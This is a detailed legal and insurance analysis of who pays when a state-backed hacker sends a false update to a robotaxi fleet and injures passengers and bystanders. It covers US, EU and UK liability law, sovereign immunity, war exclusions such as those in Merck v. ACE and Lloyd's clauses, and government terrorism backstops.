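Jurors rarely work through such arithmetic, and they may resent a company that did. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank after hearing that the company had rejected cheap fixes. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. The engineers' rejected proposal would probably hurt the robotaxi company more than any estimate of *P*, because it shows that the company knew about the weakness and had a way to fix it.

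### Whether the enemy's act excuses the company

The company's main defense would be that the hackers caused the injuries. American courts often treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, unless the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the crime.

The closest precedent for attackers turning a civilian product into a weapon is *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. About 70 injured people and representatives of the dead, and ten entities that had lost property, sued airlines, security firms, Boeing, the owners of the World Trade Center and others. The defendants asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the claims, and he refused in nearly every respect.

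The airlines admitted a duty to their passengers but denied owing one to people on the ground. Hellerstein disagreed, partly because the airlines controlled who boarded and were best placed to prevent a hijacking. The airlines also argued that nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a building to destroy it before. He answered that a crash was a foreseeable result of a hijacking, and that the airlines did not have to foresee exactly how it would happen. A robotaxi company would likewise get little help from arguing that no state has yet forced a fleet of cars to brake.

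The claims against Boeing concerned cockpit doors that hijackers could force open. Boeing argued that the hijackers were not the doors' intended users, but Hellerstein replied that the pilots were, and they wanted the doors to stay shut. A signature check similarly serves a passenger by keeping attackers out. Boeing also argued that federal rules had not required an impenetrable door, but he did not dismiss the claims on that ground. A robotaxi company that had followed NHTSA's voluntary guidance could expect a similar ruling.

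Boeing relied on several earlier cases in which defendants had escaped liability for someone else's act.

| Case | What happened | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines Flight 007 | Soviet fighters shot down an off-course airliner in 1983, and families blamed Boeing's navigation system | Boeing could neither foresee that the Soviet Union would break international conventions nor guard against it |
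| Oklahoma City and the 1993 World Trade Center attack | Bombers made explosives from fertilizer | The makers had no control over who bought and altered a useful product |
| Baltimore & Ohio Railroad | A six-year-old threw a track switch and derailed a train | The standard type of switch had been in use for over 40 years, and nobody had tampered with this one |

The airliner case helps a robotaxi company most because the attacker was a state. But Boeing could not have stopped a missile, whereas the company could have checked a second signature. State hacking of civilian firms is also much easier to foresee now, after NotPetya, Stryker and Iran's published lists of targets. The fertilizer cases help the company even less. The hackers did alter the cars' software, but the company has access to its cars every day, while a fertilizer maker loses control of each bag when it sells it.

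The September 11 ruling has limits as a precedent. Hellerstein had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, and decided only that they could go on to gather evidence. Nearly all the death and injury claims later settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines or Boeing were to blame. Congress had also capped the defendants' liability at their insurance cover, which made it easier to let the cases continue.

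Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein rules United not liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* reports that Hellerstein later set a limit on liability, finding that United Airlines owed no duty to those who sued over the collapse of a third tower, which debris from one of the Twin Towers had struck. A robotaxi company could similarly argue that it owed no duty to a patient whose ambulance got stuck a mile from the nearest stopped car. People who lose only money have an even weaker claim. After two construction accidents closed parts of midtown Manhattan, New York's highest court allowed claims for injury and property damage but rejected those of businesses that had lost only income.

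### Strict liability for a defective car

Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes. The rule varies by US state. Virginia does not recognize it, so Hellerstein dismissed the strict liability claims over the plane that hit the Pentagon. He allowed such claims to continue over the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania.

Pennsylvania's courts weigh factors such as how serious the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, and whether the manufacturer can spread the loss through prices or insurance. This resembles the negligence test, but the court judges the product rather than the managers' conduct. The 12 injured people would argue that a car is defective if it needs only one signature to accept software.

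The company has two decent arguments against strict liability. The first is that a claimant must show the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer, and the harmful code arrived years later. However, the single signature check was part of the car from the beginning. The second is that strict liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the company sold rides rather than cars. Some courts may accept this, which would leave the passengers with a negligence claim. The company might not gain much, because many states hold taxi and bus companies to an especially high standard of care towards passengers.

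### What RAND concluded in 2019

The fullest American study of the question is *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They started from real hacks of vehicles and real damage, and developed four scenarios:

- A lone hacker disables a car and demands a ransom from its owner.
- A hacker steers a military officer's car into a jet parked on a base.
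- Hackers manipulate traffic lights and cause crashes at intersections.
- Malware planted in a rental car spreads to the company's other systems and exposes customers' credit card details.

The 2019 RAND report *When Autonomous Vehicles Are Hacked, Who Is Liable?* concluded that existing law is flexible enough to handle most claims over hacked vehicles, at least after small and medium-sized attacks. Distributors and the makers of vehicles, parts and software could all be sued. An owner could be liable after rejecting a security update that would have kept a hacker out. Government agencies would probably be immune for decisions about adapting roads to automated vehicles, but perhaps not for routine tasks such as maintenance.

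Winkelman and colleagues expected liability to depend mostly on foreseeability, especially on whether anyone already knew that attackers had exploited the weakness. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it ignores reports of attacks on its competitors. But under their approach, a company has its best defense when a state has saved an unknown flaw for a war, so the first people injured in the attack may have the weakest claims.

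The attacker is not identified as a state in any of the study's four scenarios. The study is reassuring about an attack that injures 12 people, but not about one that kills 160. The researchers warned that a very large attack could cause bankruptcies and leave victims unpaid, and suggested that policymakers consider government support for insurers.

### Suits over weaknesses nobody has exploited

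In *Cahen v. Toyota*, American drivers sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors in 2015 for selling them cars that hackers could take over, although no hacker had hurt them. A federal judge in California dismissed the case and an appeals court agreed, because researchers had hacked such cars only in controlled tests and the drivers' fear of a future attack was too speculative.

*Flynn v. FCA* began after the 2015 Jeep demonstration. Jeep owners said they had overpaid for vehicles with a hidden weakness. The case reached class certification, but in 2022 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that it could not continue because the owners had not supported their claimed loss with evidence when Fiat Chrysler challenged it.

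Federal courts may hear a case only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury or faces one that is imminent. The 12 people in the example meet this requirement, but it means lawsuits put little pressure on a company to fix a weakness before someone exploits it. Until then, regulators and cities can act instead, for example through permit conditions.

### Why the attacking state is rarely a defendant

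The state that sent the false update is the most culpable party, but American courts can seldom hear a claim against it. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign states are immune unless an exception applies. The exception for injuries from wrongful acts in the United States seems to fit.

A federal appeals court in Washington interpreted the exception narrowly in 2017, in *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*. A man using the pseudonym Kidane said he had been tricked into downloading a program that let Ethiopia spy on him. Judge Henderson wrote that the exception applies only if the whole wrongful act occurred in the United States. Lawfare explains that the alleged hack did not qualify because it was planned, programmed and sent from abroad. On this reading, the 12 injured people would also lose if the hackers had acted from abroad, even though every injury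 happened on an American street. By contrast, a court in 1980 allowed a claim against Chile over a car bomb that agents had planted in person in Washington.

Two exceptions for terrorism may help a few claimants. The first applies to countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran but not Russia or China. The same appeals court held in 2024 that an attack intended to kill does not qualify under this exception if nobody dies. The second, which Congress added in 2016, allows claims over international terrorism on American soil wherever the foreign state acted, but it excludes acts of war. The 12 might therefore have a case under the second exception if the attack was meant to intimidate the public and was not part of an armed conflict.

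Some courts outside the United States don't follow the American rule. In 2022 the High Court in London refused Saudi Arabia immunity from a critic's claim that it had infected his phones with spyware. However, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states keep their immunity for what their armed forces do during an armed conflict, even in the country whose court hears the case. Claimants who win may also struggle to collect. American courts have awarded billions of dollars against Iran, and most of it remains unpaid.

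### The European Union's new rules

In the EU, the injured people would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The relevant law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date that a recent correction moved one day earlier. Older cars stay under rules from 1985. But the law treats a car as a new product once a software update substantially changes it, so a major update could bring an old fleet under the new rules.

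A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the robotaxi company can be liable as one even though it never sold its cars. If it had bought finished robotaxis and only run them, the carmaker would be the main defendant. The robotaxi company's back end could still count as a component of the car if the carmaker had agreed to the connection, and the robotaxi company could then be liable for defects in the back end.

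| Subject | Rule | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It is a product, even when it runs in the cloud | Cars and much of the back end are covered |
| Security | A weakness can make a product defective | The single signature could be the defect |
| Updates | A maker that can still update a product answers for defects that arise later through software it controls | "The car was fine when it left us" is no defense to a later software defect |
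| Missing updates | A maker is liable if it fails to supply a needed security update, unless supply or installation is beyond its control | Ignoring a known flaw is risky |
| Acts of third parties | They do not reduce the maker's liability for a defective product | The hackers' guilt does not help the company |
| Lost connection | A product that becomes unsafe without the internet may be defective | Cars that stop dangerously when a network fails could also lead to claims |
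| Evidence | Courts can order disclosure, and presume a defect if a company refuses | The engineers' proposal would probably come out |
| Terms of service | They cannot limit liability to an injured person | Passengers cannot sign their claims away |

The rule on third parties dates from 1985, but the directive's introduction now gives someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness as an example. The rule is the biggest difference from American law, under which the company could argue for years over whether the attack was a superseding cause.

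However, the rule on third parties applies only if the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not specify whether people are entitled to expect a car to withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. If a court decided that they are not, there would be no defect and the rule would not apply.

The injured people would still start with an advantage, because a court must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. A car braking hard for no reason would probably qualify. The company could try to rebut the presumption, but it would struggle to show that one signature was enough when its own engineers had asked for two.

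The manufacturer would have a better case if its cars had checked both signatures and the hackers had used a flaw unknown to everyone else. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this is hard to prove when somebody did discover it.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to property that is not used exclusively for work. A business that lost an evening's trade would have to claim under other laws. The directive does not cap total compensation, and the manufacturers of a car and of a defective part can each be liable for the full amount.

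EU countries had to put these rules into national law by December 9, 2026, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

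A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws will still differ in places after every country has done so. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to rely on a presumption when the technology is complex.

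### Britain, where the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the 12 people would not need to prove carelessness or a defect. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, so the injured people do not have to wait for the companies to settle their dispute over signing keys.

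The Act lets an insurer refuse, in some circumstances, to pay the policyholder for an accident caused by forbidden software changes or a failure to install a safety-critical update. The insurer cannot refuse to pay a third party such as the cyclist on these grounds, though it may reclaim the money from a policyholder who was at fault.

The Act applies when no individual is controlling the car or needs to monitor it, and it does not mention hackers. It probably covers the false update, because software was still driving. If a hacker had steered the cars live from abroad, an insurer could argue that an individual was in control. Parliament could remove this doubt by adding one sentence to the Act.

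The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds duties for companies. In 2025, the government planned to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027. Each authorized vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and a service with no one in charge inside the car needs a licensed operator. The government must write safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorization. A company also commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information about safety, and the offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If the example company had told regulators that its cars checked two signatures, it could be prosecuted for that statement.

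Neither Act's rules on civil claims cover Northern Ireland in the same way as Great Britain, and CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the EU directive. An operator with cars in both London and Belfast would therefore face two sets of rules in the UK.

### Whether a firm should pay for an enemy's act

Boeing argued against liability when it appealed the September 11 ruling, saying, "The issue at hand is terrorism not negligence," according to Shannon in FlightGlobal. No private company can reliably keep out a hostile intelligence service, and the threat of lawsuits might keep robotaxis off the road even if they are safer than human drivers. A court would also have to judge the company's precautions after learning from the attack which one was missing, and judges warn against deciding "with the wisdom born of the event".

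The case for holding the company liable is that it decides how much harm a successful attack can do. In the example, splitting the fleet limited the false update to 200 cars. At the same rate of injury, an update that reached 800 cars would have hurt 48 people. A company that must compensate everyone injured has a financial reason to divide its fleet, and no regulator has to work out the right number of groups. If the company pays nothing because the attacker was a state, it saves money by leaving the fleet undivided, and other people bear the risk.

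That argument holds only until the company runs out of money. The example fleet cost about $98 million, and a judgment for 160 deaths could be ten times as much. Once damages exceed what a company and its insurers can pay, raising them further gives the company no more reason to be careful and the victims no more money. An exemption for state attacks would also reward companies for blaming a state without publishing evidence, as the Russian alarm company Delta did.

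A state's involvement should not excuse a company from liability if it failed to take a precaution that would have limited the harm, whoever the attacker was. It should count in the company's favor when the only complaint is that someone got in. Under that rule, the example company would pay for the injuries that a second signature would have prevented. American negligence law can reach this result, though slowly. The EU directive is more likely to get victims paid, but it might also make a careful company pay. Britain's approach serves the injured best because they receive their money before anyone settles who is liable.

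### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. Companies want one because it is hard to know in advance what "reasonable care" requires them to build. Existing American safe harbors were not designed for hacked vehicles.

A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defense against certain claims after a data breach if its security program follows a recognized framework, but it covers stolen personal information, not physical injuries. The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 is more relevant to physical injuries. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review an anti-terrorism product, and if the department approves it, claims after a terrorist attack cannot exceed an agreed amount of insurance. This protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares the attack an act of terrorism, which is far from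 certain for a covert operation by a state. In 2023 the White House proposed making software companies liable for insecure products and protecting those that developed their products securely from liability, but Congress did not pass such a law.

Under the EU directive, a product is presumed defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the injury that occurred. Obeying every rule does not prove that the product was safe, and a company can use a legal requirement as a defense only if the requirement itself caused the defect. A certificate under UN Regulation No. 155 would therefore be useful evidence in court, but it would not by itself protect the company from liability.

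Critics of safe harbors worry that companies will do only what the standard requires. Because the theft of a signing key scores so low under the standard risk rating, the example company could have passed a review of its documents while still relying on a single signature. If passing had given the company full immunity, the 12 injured people would have received nothing from it.

A safe harbor for robotaxis should depend on tests of the cars. An outside laboratory could check that a car rejects a file with only one valid signature, and that no single key works on more than 200 cars. The protection should lapse after perhaps two years, because attackers improve, and it should not cover a flaw that the company knew about and left open. It should limit only punitive damages and the part of a very large judgment that would bankrupt the company, with a public fund paying the rest. The company would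 know in advance what it has to build, and injured people would still be compensated.

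## Insuring against attacks by states

Insurance makes injured people more likely to be compensated, but an insurer must first price the risk. The earlier estimates put the expected cost of an attack that crashes the example fleet at between about $2,000 and $10 million a year, or $2 to $10,000 per car. An insurer that charged $2 per car could go bankrupt, and a company quoted $10,000 per car would probably not buy the insurance.

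### Why insurers fear these losses

Ordinary motor insurance works because crashes are common and mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, about ten companies claim in a typical year, for an average total of $100 million, and the total rarely exceeds $200 million. If a single attack hits all 1,000 together, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion at once about once a century. That could easily happen before it had saved enough to pay.

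NotPetya showed insurers that a state attack can hit policyholders across a whole market. The broker Howden explains in *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks* that such incidents threaten insurers' balance sheets because they affect so many policyholders.

Insurers also have little history to work from. A manager at a trade body for Lloyd's insurers complained in 2018 about the lack of data, according to Intelligent Insurer's *LMA report finds widespread use of cyber exclusions in many classes*. Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share large risks, relies heavily on hypothetical disasters instead. In a presentation to a US Treasury advisory committee, Lloyd's (2022) listed four, including a power blackout and a failure that spreads through cloud services.

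Insurers have excluded war from ordinary policies since the 18th century for much the same reasons. Dutch law forbids them to cover war damage except in specific circumstances, according to Stibbe's *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*. A war exclusion is a clause that removes cover for losses caused by war or, in newer wordings, by state-backed cyber operations. The older wordings did not mention computers, and that omission became very expensive in 2017.

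### Merck v. ACE

NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the drug maker Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its 26 property policies provided up to $1.75 billion in coverage above a $150 million deductible, and they expressly included the corruption of data and software.

The insurers refused to pay. Their policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. They conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike" but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that the attackers very likely worked for Russia. Merck disputed this, and the courts never had to decide who was right.

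The trial court ruled for Merck. Simpson Thacher's *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims* (2022) dates the decision to January 13, 2022, but the appeal judges date the order to December 6, 2021. The court reasoned that Merck could expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare, because the insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks and had not changed their wording.

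Eight insurers appealed over $699,475,000, just under 40% of Merck's cover, and lost on May 1, 2023. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division held that the exclusion required "the involvement of military action". New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the insurer has to prove that one applies. The judges found that an attack on a civilian accounting firm and its civilian customers did not qualify, even if a government had ordered it.

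The older cases the judges discussed show that a firm can lose its cover even when it is only a bystander. During the Vietnam War, a parachute flare from an aircraft drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it. Nobody had aimed at the plant, but its insurer did not have to pay because the flare was part of a military operation. By contrast, insurers did have to pay for a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up, because the hijackers were not acting for a government at war.

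Critics find the Merck ruling hard to defend as a rule for other cases. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* calls the ruling's line between physical and cyber warfare arbitrary. Stibbe's commentary argues that the judges gave too much weight to the civilian target and too little to who attacked it. The judges also described the attack as outside any armed conflict, which is debatable because Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. They refused to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover.

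The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*. The terms are confidential. The 2023 ruling still binds lower courts in New Jersey and may persuade judges elsewhere, according to a London lawyer quoted in Commercial Risk's *Cyber war debate rumbles on as Merck settles with insurers* (2024). An English court might well decide differently, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026).

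The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich, which used a war exclusion to deny more than $100 million in NotPetya claims. They settled in November 2022, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*, so that case produced no ruling on the exclusion either.

### What Lloyd's required

Lloyd's responded by changing the wording. Its insurers had been using more than 40 war clauses, the most common of which dated from 1938. In August 2022, Lloyd's ordered that from March 31, 2023, every standalone cyber policy sold there must exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or its ability to function. Each policy must also exclude war and set out how the parties will attribute an attack. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) warned that this could make Lloyd's policies inconsistent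 with those sold elsewhere. Simmons & Simmons found in March 2026 that many insurers outside Lloyd's still used something close to the 1938 wording, so another dispute like Merck's remains possible.

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that run Lloyd's insurance syndicates, published four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. The table shows what each clause excludes from cover.

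| Clause | State attack that is part of a war | State attack outside war that does major harm to a country | Lesser state attack outside war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (LMA 5564) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No. 2 (LMA 5565) | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to a stated limit |
| No. 3 (LMA 5566) | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| No. 4 (LMA 5567) | Excluded | Excluded only for computers in the harmed country | Covered |

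Of the Lloyd's Market Association's war and cyber operation exclusions, No. 4 is the most widely adopted, according to Araullo (2026) in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*. Under the much harsher *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), a company would have no cover if a foreign government erased its computers in peacetime.

### Who decides that a state did it

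The attribution rule changed most between the two versions. Under Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and pay nothing. In the example, the government takes eight months to name the attacker, so the company could have gone without insurance money for all of that time.

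The Lloyd's Market Association's 2023 revision, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dropped the freeze on payment. The insurer and the policyholder now consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, and an official accusation is only one possible piece of it. The insurer still has to prove its case. This is fairer to the policyholder, but it gives the two sides more to argue about. An alternative version, LMA 5567B, omits the attribution rule, and an insurer that uses it has to explain to Lloyd's how it will handle attribution.

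Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers may pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. An operator needs investigators on the first evening, so it should try to get a promise to pay for the emergency response written into the contract.

The revised clause applies only to attackers who work for a state or under its direction or control. A company attacked by a criminal gang that a government merely tolerates should therefore keep its cover. The insurer may have to work out which kind of group it was from a few internet addresses and a website where the group boasts about its attacks.

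### How much harm, and where

Outside war, Clause No. 4 applies only if the attack has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security or defense or, by disrupting an essential service, on its functioning. The clause's open-ended list of essential services includes finance, health and utilities but does not mention transport. Simmons & Simmons point out that nobody has tested how severe the harm must be or how long it must last.

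Braking the 200 robotaxis would not come close to impairing a country. But the clause applies based on the harm the whole operation does to the country, not the harm to the policyholder. If the same hackers shut down hospitals nationwide that evening, the company could lose its cover because of the hospital shutdowns.

The exception for computers outside the harmed country is meant to protect bystander firms. If NotPetya did major harm to Ukraine and was not part of a war, Maersk's infected computers in Denmark would still be covered, but the one in Odesa would not. A robotaxi company with cars in several countries would also have to sort its losses by country.

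However, the exception does not apply to attacks that are part of a war or of the immediate preparation for one, so some of the firms that most need it cannot use it. The Viasat attack came on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, so a cyber insurer using Clause No. 4 could probably have refused a claim by the German wind turbine maker Enercon, although Germany was not at war and Enercon was not the target.

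One wording, from the broker Marsh, did cover firms outside the warring countries. According to Turk's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's barred this wording and similar ones from new and renewed policies as of January 1, 2025. Insurers may still sell such cover if they do so separately and explicitly. Insurance Day's *Cyber underwriters remain confident in war exclusions* (2026) reports that such products are reaching the market.

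### The clauses after the Stryker attack

Araullo presents the attack on Stryker in March 2026 as a test of whether a state-linked attack does enough harm to a country to trigger Clause No. 4. However, the amount of harm to the United States would not matter if the hackers acted as part of a war. An insurer could argue that they did, because the United States and Iran had been exchanging physical attacks since February 28.

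The insurer would still have to link the hackers to Iran. Araullo wrote on March 23 that the US government had made no formal determination. On March 19, the Justice Department had said that Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim credit for the attack, but it did not say that the ministry carried out the attack. Under the revised clause, an insurer could use that statement without waiting for anything more formal.

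Stryker does not appear to have had a cyber policy, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026), so a court may never settle the point in a dispute over Stryker's losses. Viasat's 2023 lawsuit against Lloyd's underwriters over its losses from the modem attack may be more informative.

Insurers have not agreed on one wording for war exclusions. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists about 30 entries that meet the Lloyd's requirements. Under several of them, the major-harm exclusion does not apply if the attack affects only the policyholder. That could matter to a cloud company large enough for its own outage to disrupt a country. Big companies buy cover in layers from different insurers, and Marsh says some have five or more war wordings in one program. Two of a company's insurers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same attack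 is covered.

The Lloyd's Market Association was still assessing new wordings in August 2026. In June, Adler (2026) reported in *LMA mulls renaming ‘cancelling’ war risk cover, tightening definition of war* that the association was also leading an effort to tighten the definition of war, because hostile acts short of open war were increasing.

Insurers have so far rarely invoked war exclusions in cyber policies, according to Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*. Lockton is a broker that sells these policies, but the claim is plausible because most cyberattacks are criminal. That record is less reassuring for a company worried about attacks by states. On the earlier estimates for the example fleet, 51% to 83% of the yearly chance of a successful state attack comes from years of open conflict, so Clause No. 4 could remove cover for most of the risk the company wants to insure.

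### Twelve injuries and four policies

In the liability example, hackers working for a state sent a false update to one group of robotaxis, and 12 people were hurt. At $500,000 each, their claims come to $6 million. The company also has damaged cars, servers to rebuild and perhaps months of lost trips. It has bought the four policies in the table.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Where cover may fail |
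|---|---|---|
| Motor | Injuries, other people's vehicles, repairs to the robotaxis | Exclusions for malicious cyber acts, software updates or war |
| Product liability | Injuries caused by a defective product | Cyber and war exclusions; cars the company never sold |
| Property | Buildings, equipment, income lost after physical damage | Exclusion for malicious cyber acts |
| Standalone cyber | Investigation, restoring software, lost income | Injuries and physical damage; war clauses |

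**Motor insurance** is the most natural policy for the injuries, but its wording can either cover or exclude them. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses for use in conjunction with Motor Insurance risks* (2020) lists 12 model clauses. One confirms cover for death and injury. Another excludes losses from malicious acts, whether the policyholder or someone else suffers them. A third excludes damage caused by over-the-air updates, but Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) describes this exclusion as limited to the policyholder's own losses. Under that clause, the company would have to pay for repairs to its own cars, but the cyclist could still claim.

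IRMI's *ISO Files Auto Terrorism Exclusion for Commercial Auto Program* notes that American commercial motor policies also exclude war from their liability cover. The standard wording refers to a military force, so the reasoning in Merck should help the company in peacetime. It would help much less if the hackers were soldiers in a war against the United States. In Britain, the law on automated vehicles protects injured people from many of these arguments by making the insurer pay them first.

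**Product liability.** Small differences in wording can decide whether a liability policy covers injuries from a cyberattack. For Canadian policies, Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber and Data Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for every loss connected with a cyberattack, while its *Cyber and Data Limited Exclusion 2* (2025) leaves injuries and property damage covered. American buyers have to check for similar differences. Exclusions for lost data usually preserve cover for injury claims, but *Cover for Cyber and Data* describes an add-on that removes this protection. It also describes a separate exclusion for cyber incidents, introduced in 2023. Standard war exclusions exist for product policies too, according to PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025).

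Standard American product cover also does not apply to products still in a company's possession, such as the robotaxis it owns and operates. General liability policies usually exclude a company's own vehicles, which are meant to be covered by its motor insurance. A supplier that sold a robotaxi company a faulty computer may therefore have better product cover than the robotaxi company.

**Property.** Merck won under a property policy, but few companies could now buy the same protection. Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage* says most property policies contain cyber exclusions. BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* explains that a common clause, LMA 5400, still covers a fire or explosion after an accidental computer failure but not after a malicious act. If the false update had also overheated batteries and burned down a depot, the property insurer could refuse to pay for the building.

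A **standalone cyber policy** should pay for investigators, clean software and some lost income. In peacetime, Clause No. 4 would probably not block payment, because an attack on 200 cars would not do major harm to a country. But cyber policies usually exclude injuries, so the 12 people would get nothing from it. If the attack was part of a war, the company could lose the rest of its cover too.

The company could therefore have four policies and still have to pay the $6 million itself. The motor insurer could refuse to pay because the act was malicious, and the cyber insurer because people were injured. Sometimes two policies instead cover the same loss, and each insurer wants the other to pay. Simmons & Simmons cite an English case in which the court let the policyholder choose which insurer to claim from.

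Before renewing, the company should describe the false update to each insurer and ask in writing whether that insurer would pay for the injuries, in peacetime and in war. It should also ask for the same wording on war in every layer of its insurance. A city could require the motor insurer's answer as a condition of the permit, since its residents would be among the injured.

### What the US terrorism program would pay

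A government backstop is a public scheme that pays losses too large or too uncertain for private insurers. Congress created the main American one through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, after insurers began withdrawing terrorism cover following September 11. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in certain commercial policies, and the federal government shares very large losses with them. Congress last extended the program in 2019, to December 31, 2027.

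The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, and the attackers must have meant to coerce the American public or government. The damage must generally be in the United States and cost insurers more than $5 million. A covert attack is hard to certify because nobody has stated its purpose. The Treasury certified no acts of terrorism in the program's first two decades, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

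The Secretary cannot certify an act that is part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation claims. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so this restriction would not rule out an attack during an undeclared war like the one with Iran. But the program generally reimburses insurers only for what their policies cover. If a policy's war exclusion applies, the insurer pays nothing, so the government has no payment to reimburse.

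Congress removed commercial motor insurance from the program in 2005, so the policy that would most naturally cover the 12 injuries gets no federal support. The program does include general liability policies and, under Treasury guidance from 2016, standalone cyber policies.

Federal payments also start only when insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million, far above the $6 million in the example. Suppose instead that an attack killed 160 people and led to $2.1 billion in claims under one insurer's general liability policies. The insurer would first pay 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the program covers. If those premiums were $2 billion, it would first pay $400 million, and the government would then pay 80% of the remaining $1.7 billion, or about $1.4 billion. The government would pay nothing if the claims were made under motor policies.

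### Paying victims, insurers or the company

After September 11, Congress passed a law that capped the airlines' liability at their insurance cover and created a fund to compensate victims directly. Families who accepted money from the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines. The original fund paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. About 97% of eligible families of the dead took part. The fund paid quickly compared with mass litigation, but Congress designed it after the attack, and victims of a hacked fleet could not count on Congress being as generous again.

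Since 2019, British motor insurers have had an arrangement in place to share the cost of terrorist attacks that use vehicles. Terrorists had used vehicles to kill people in London in 2017, and a single insurer could have faced an enormous bill because injury cover under British motor policies has no upper limit. The insurers share the cost through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body that already compensated victims of uninsured drivers, and use no public money. It is unclear whether a foreign state's false update would count as terrorism, and a very large attack could strain all the insurers at once.

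In September 2025, the British government instead helped a company, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, after a criminal cyberattack that stopped its production for about five weeks. The government offered a guarantee expected to support up to £1.5 billion in bank lending, mainly to protect the carmaker's suppliers. The company has to repay what it borrows. A robotaxi operator might use a similar loan to survive a four-month suspension, but the guarantee would not compensate an injured cyclist.

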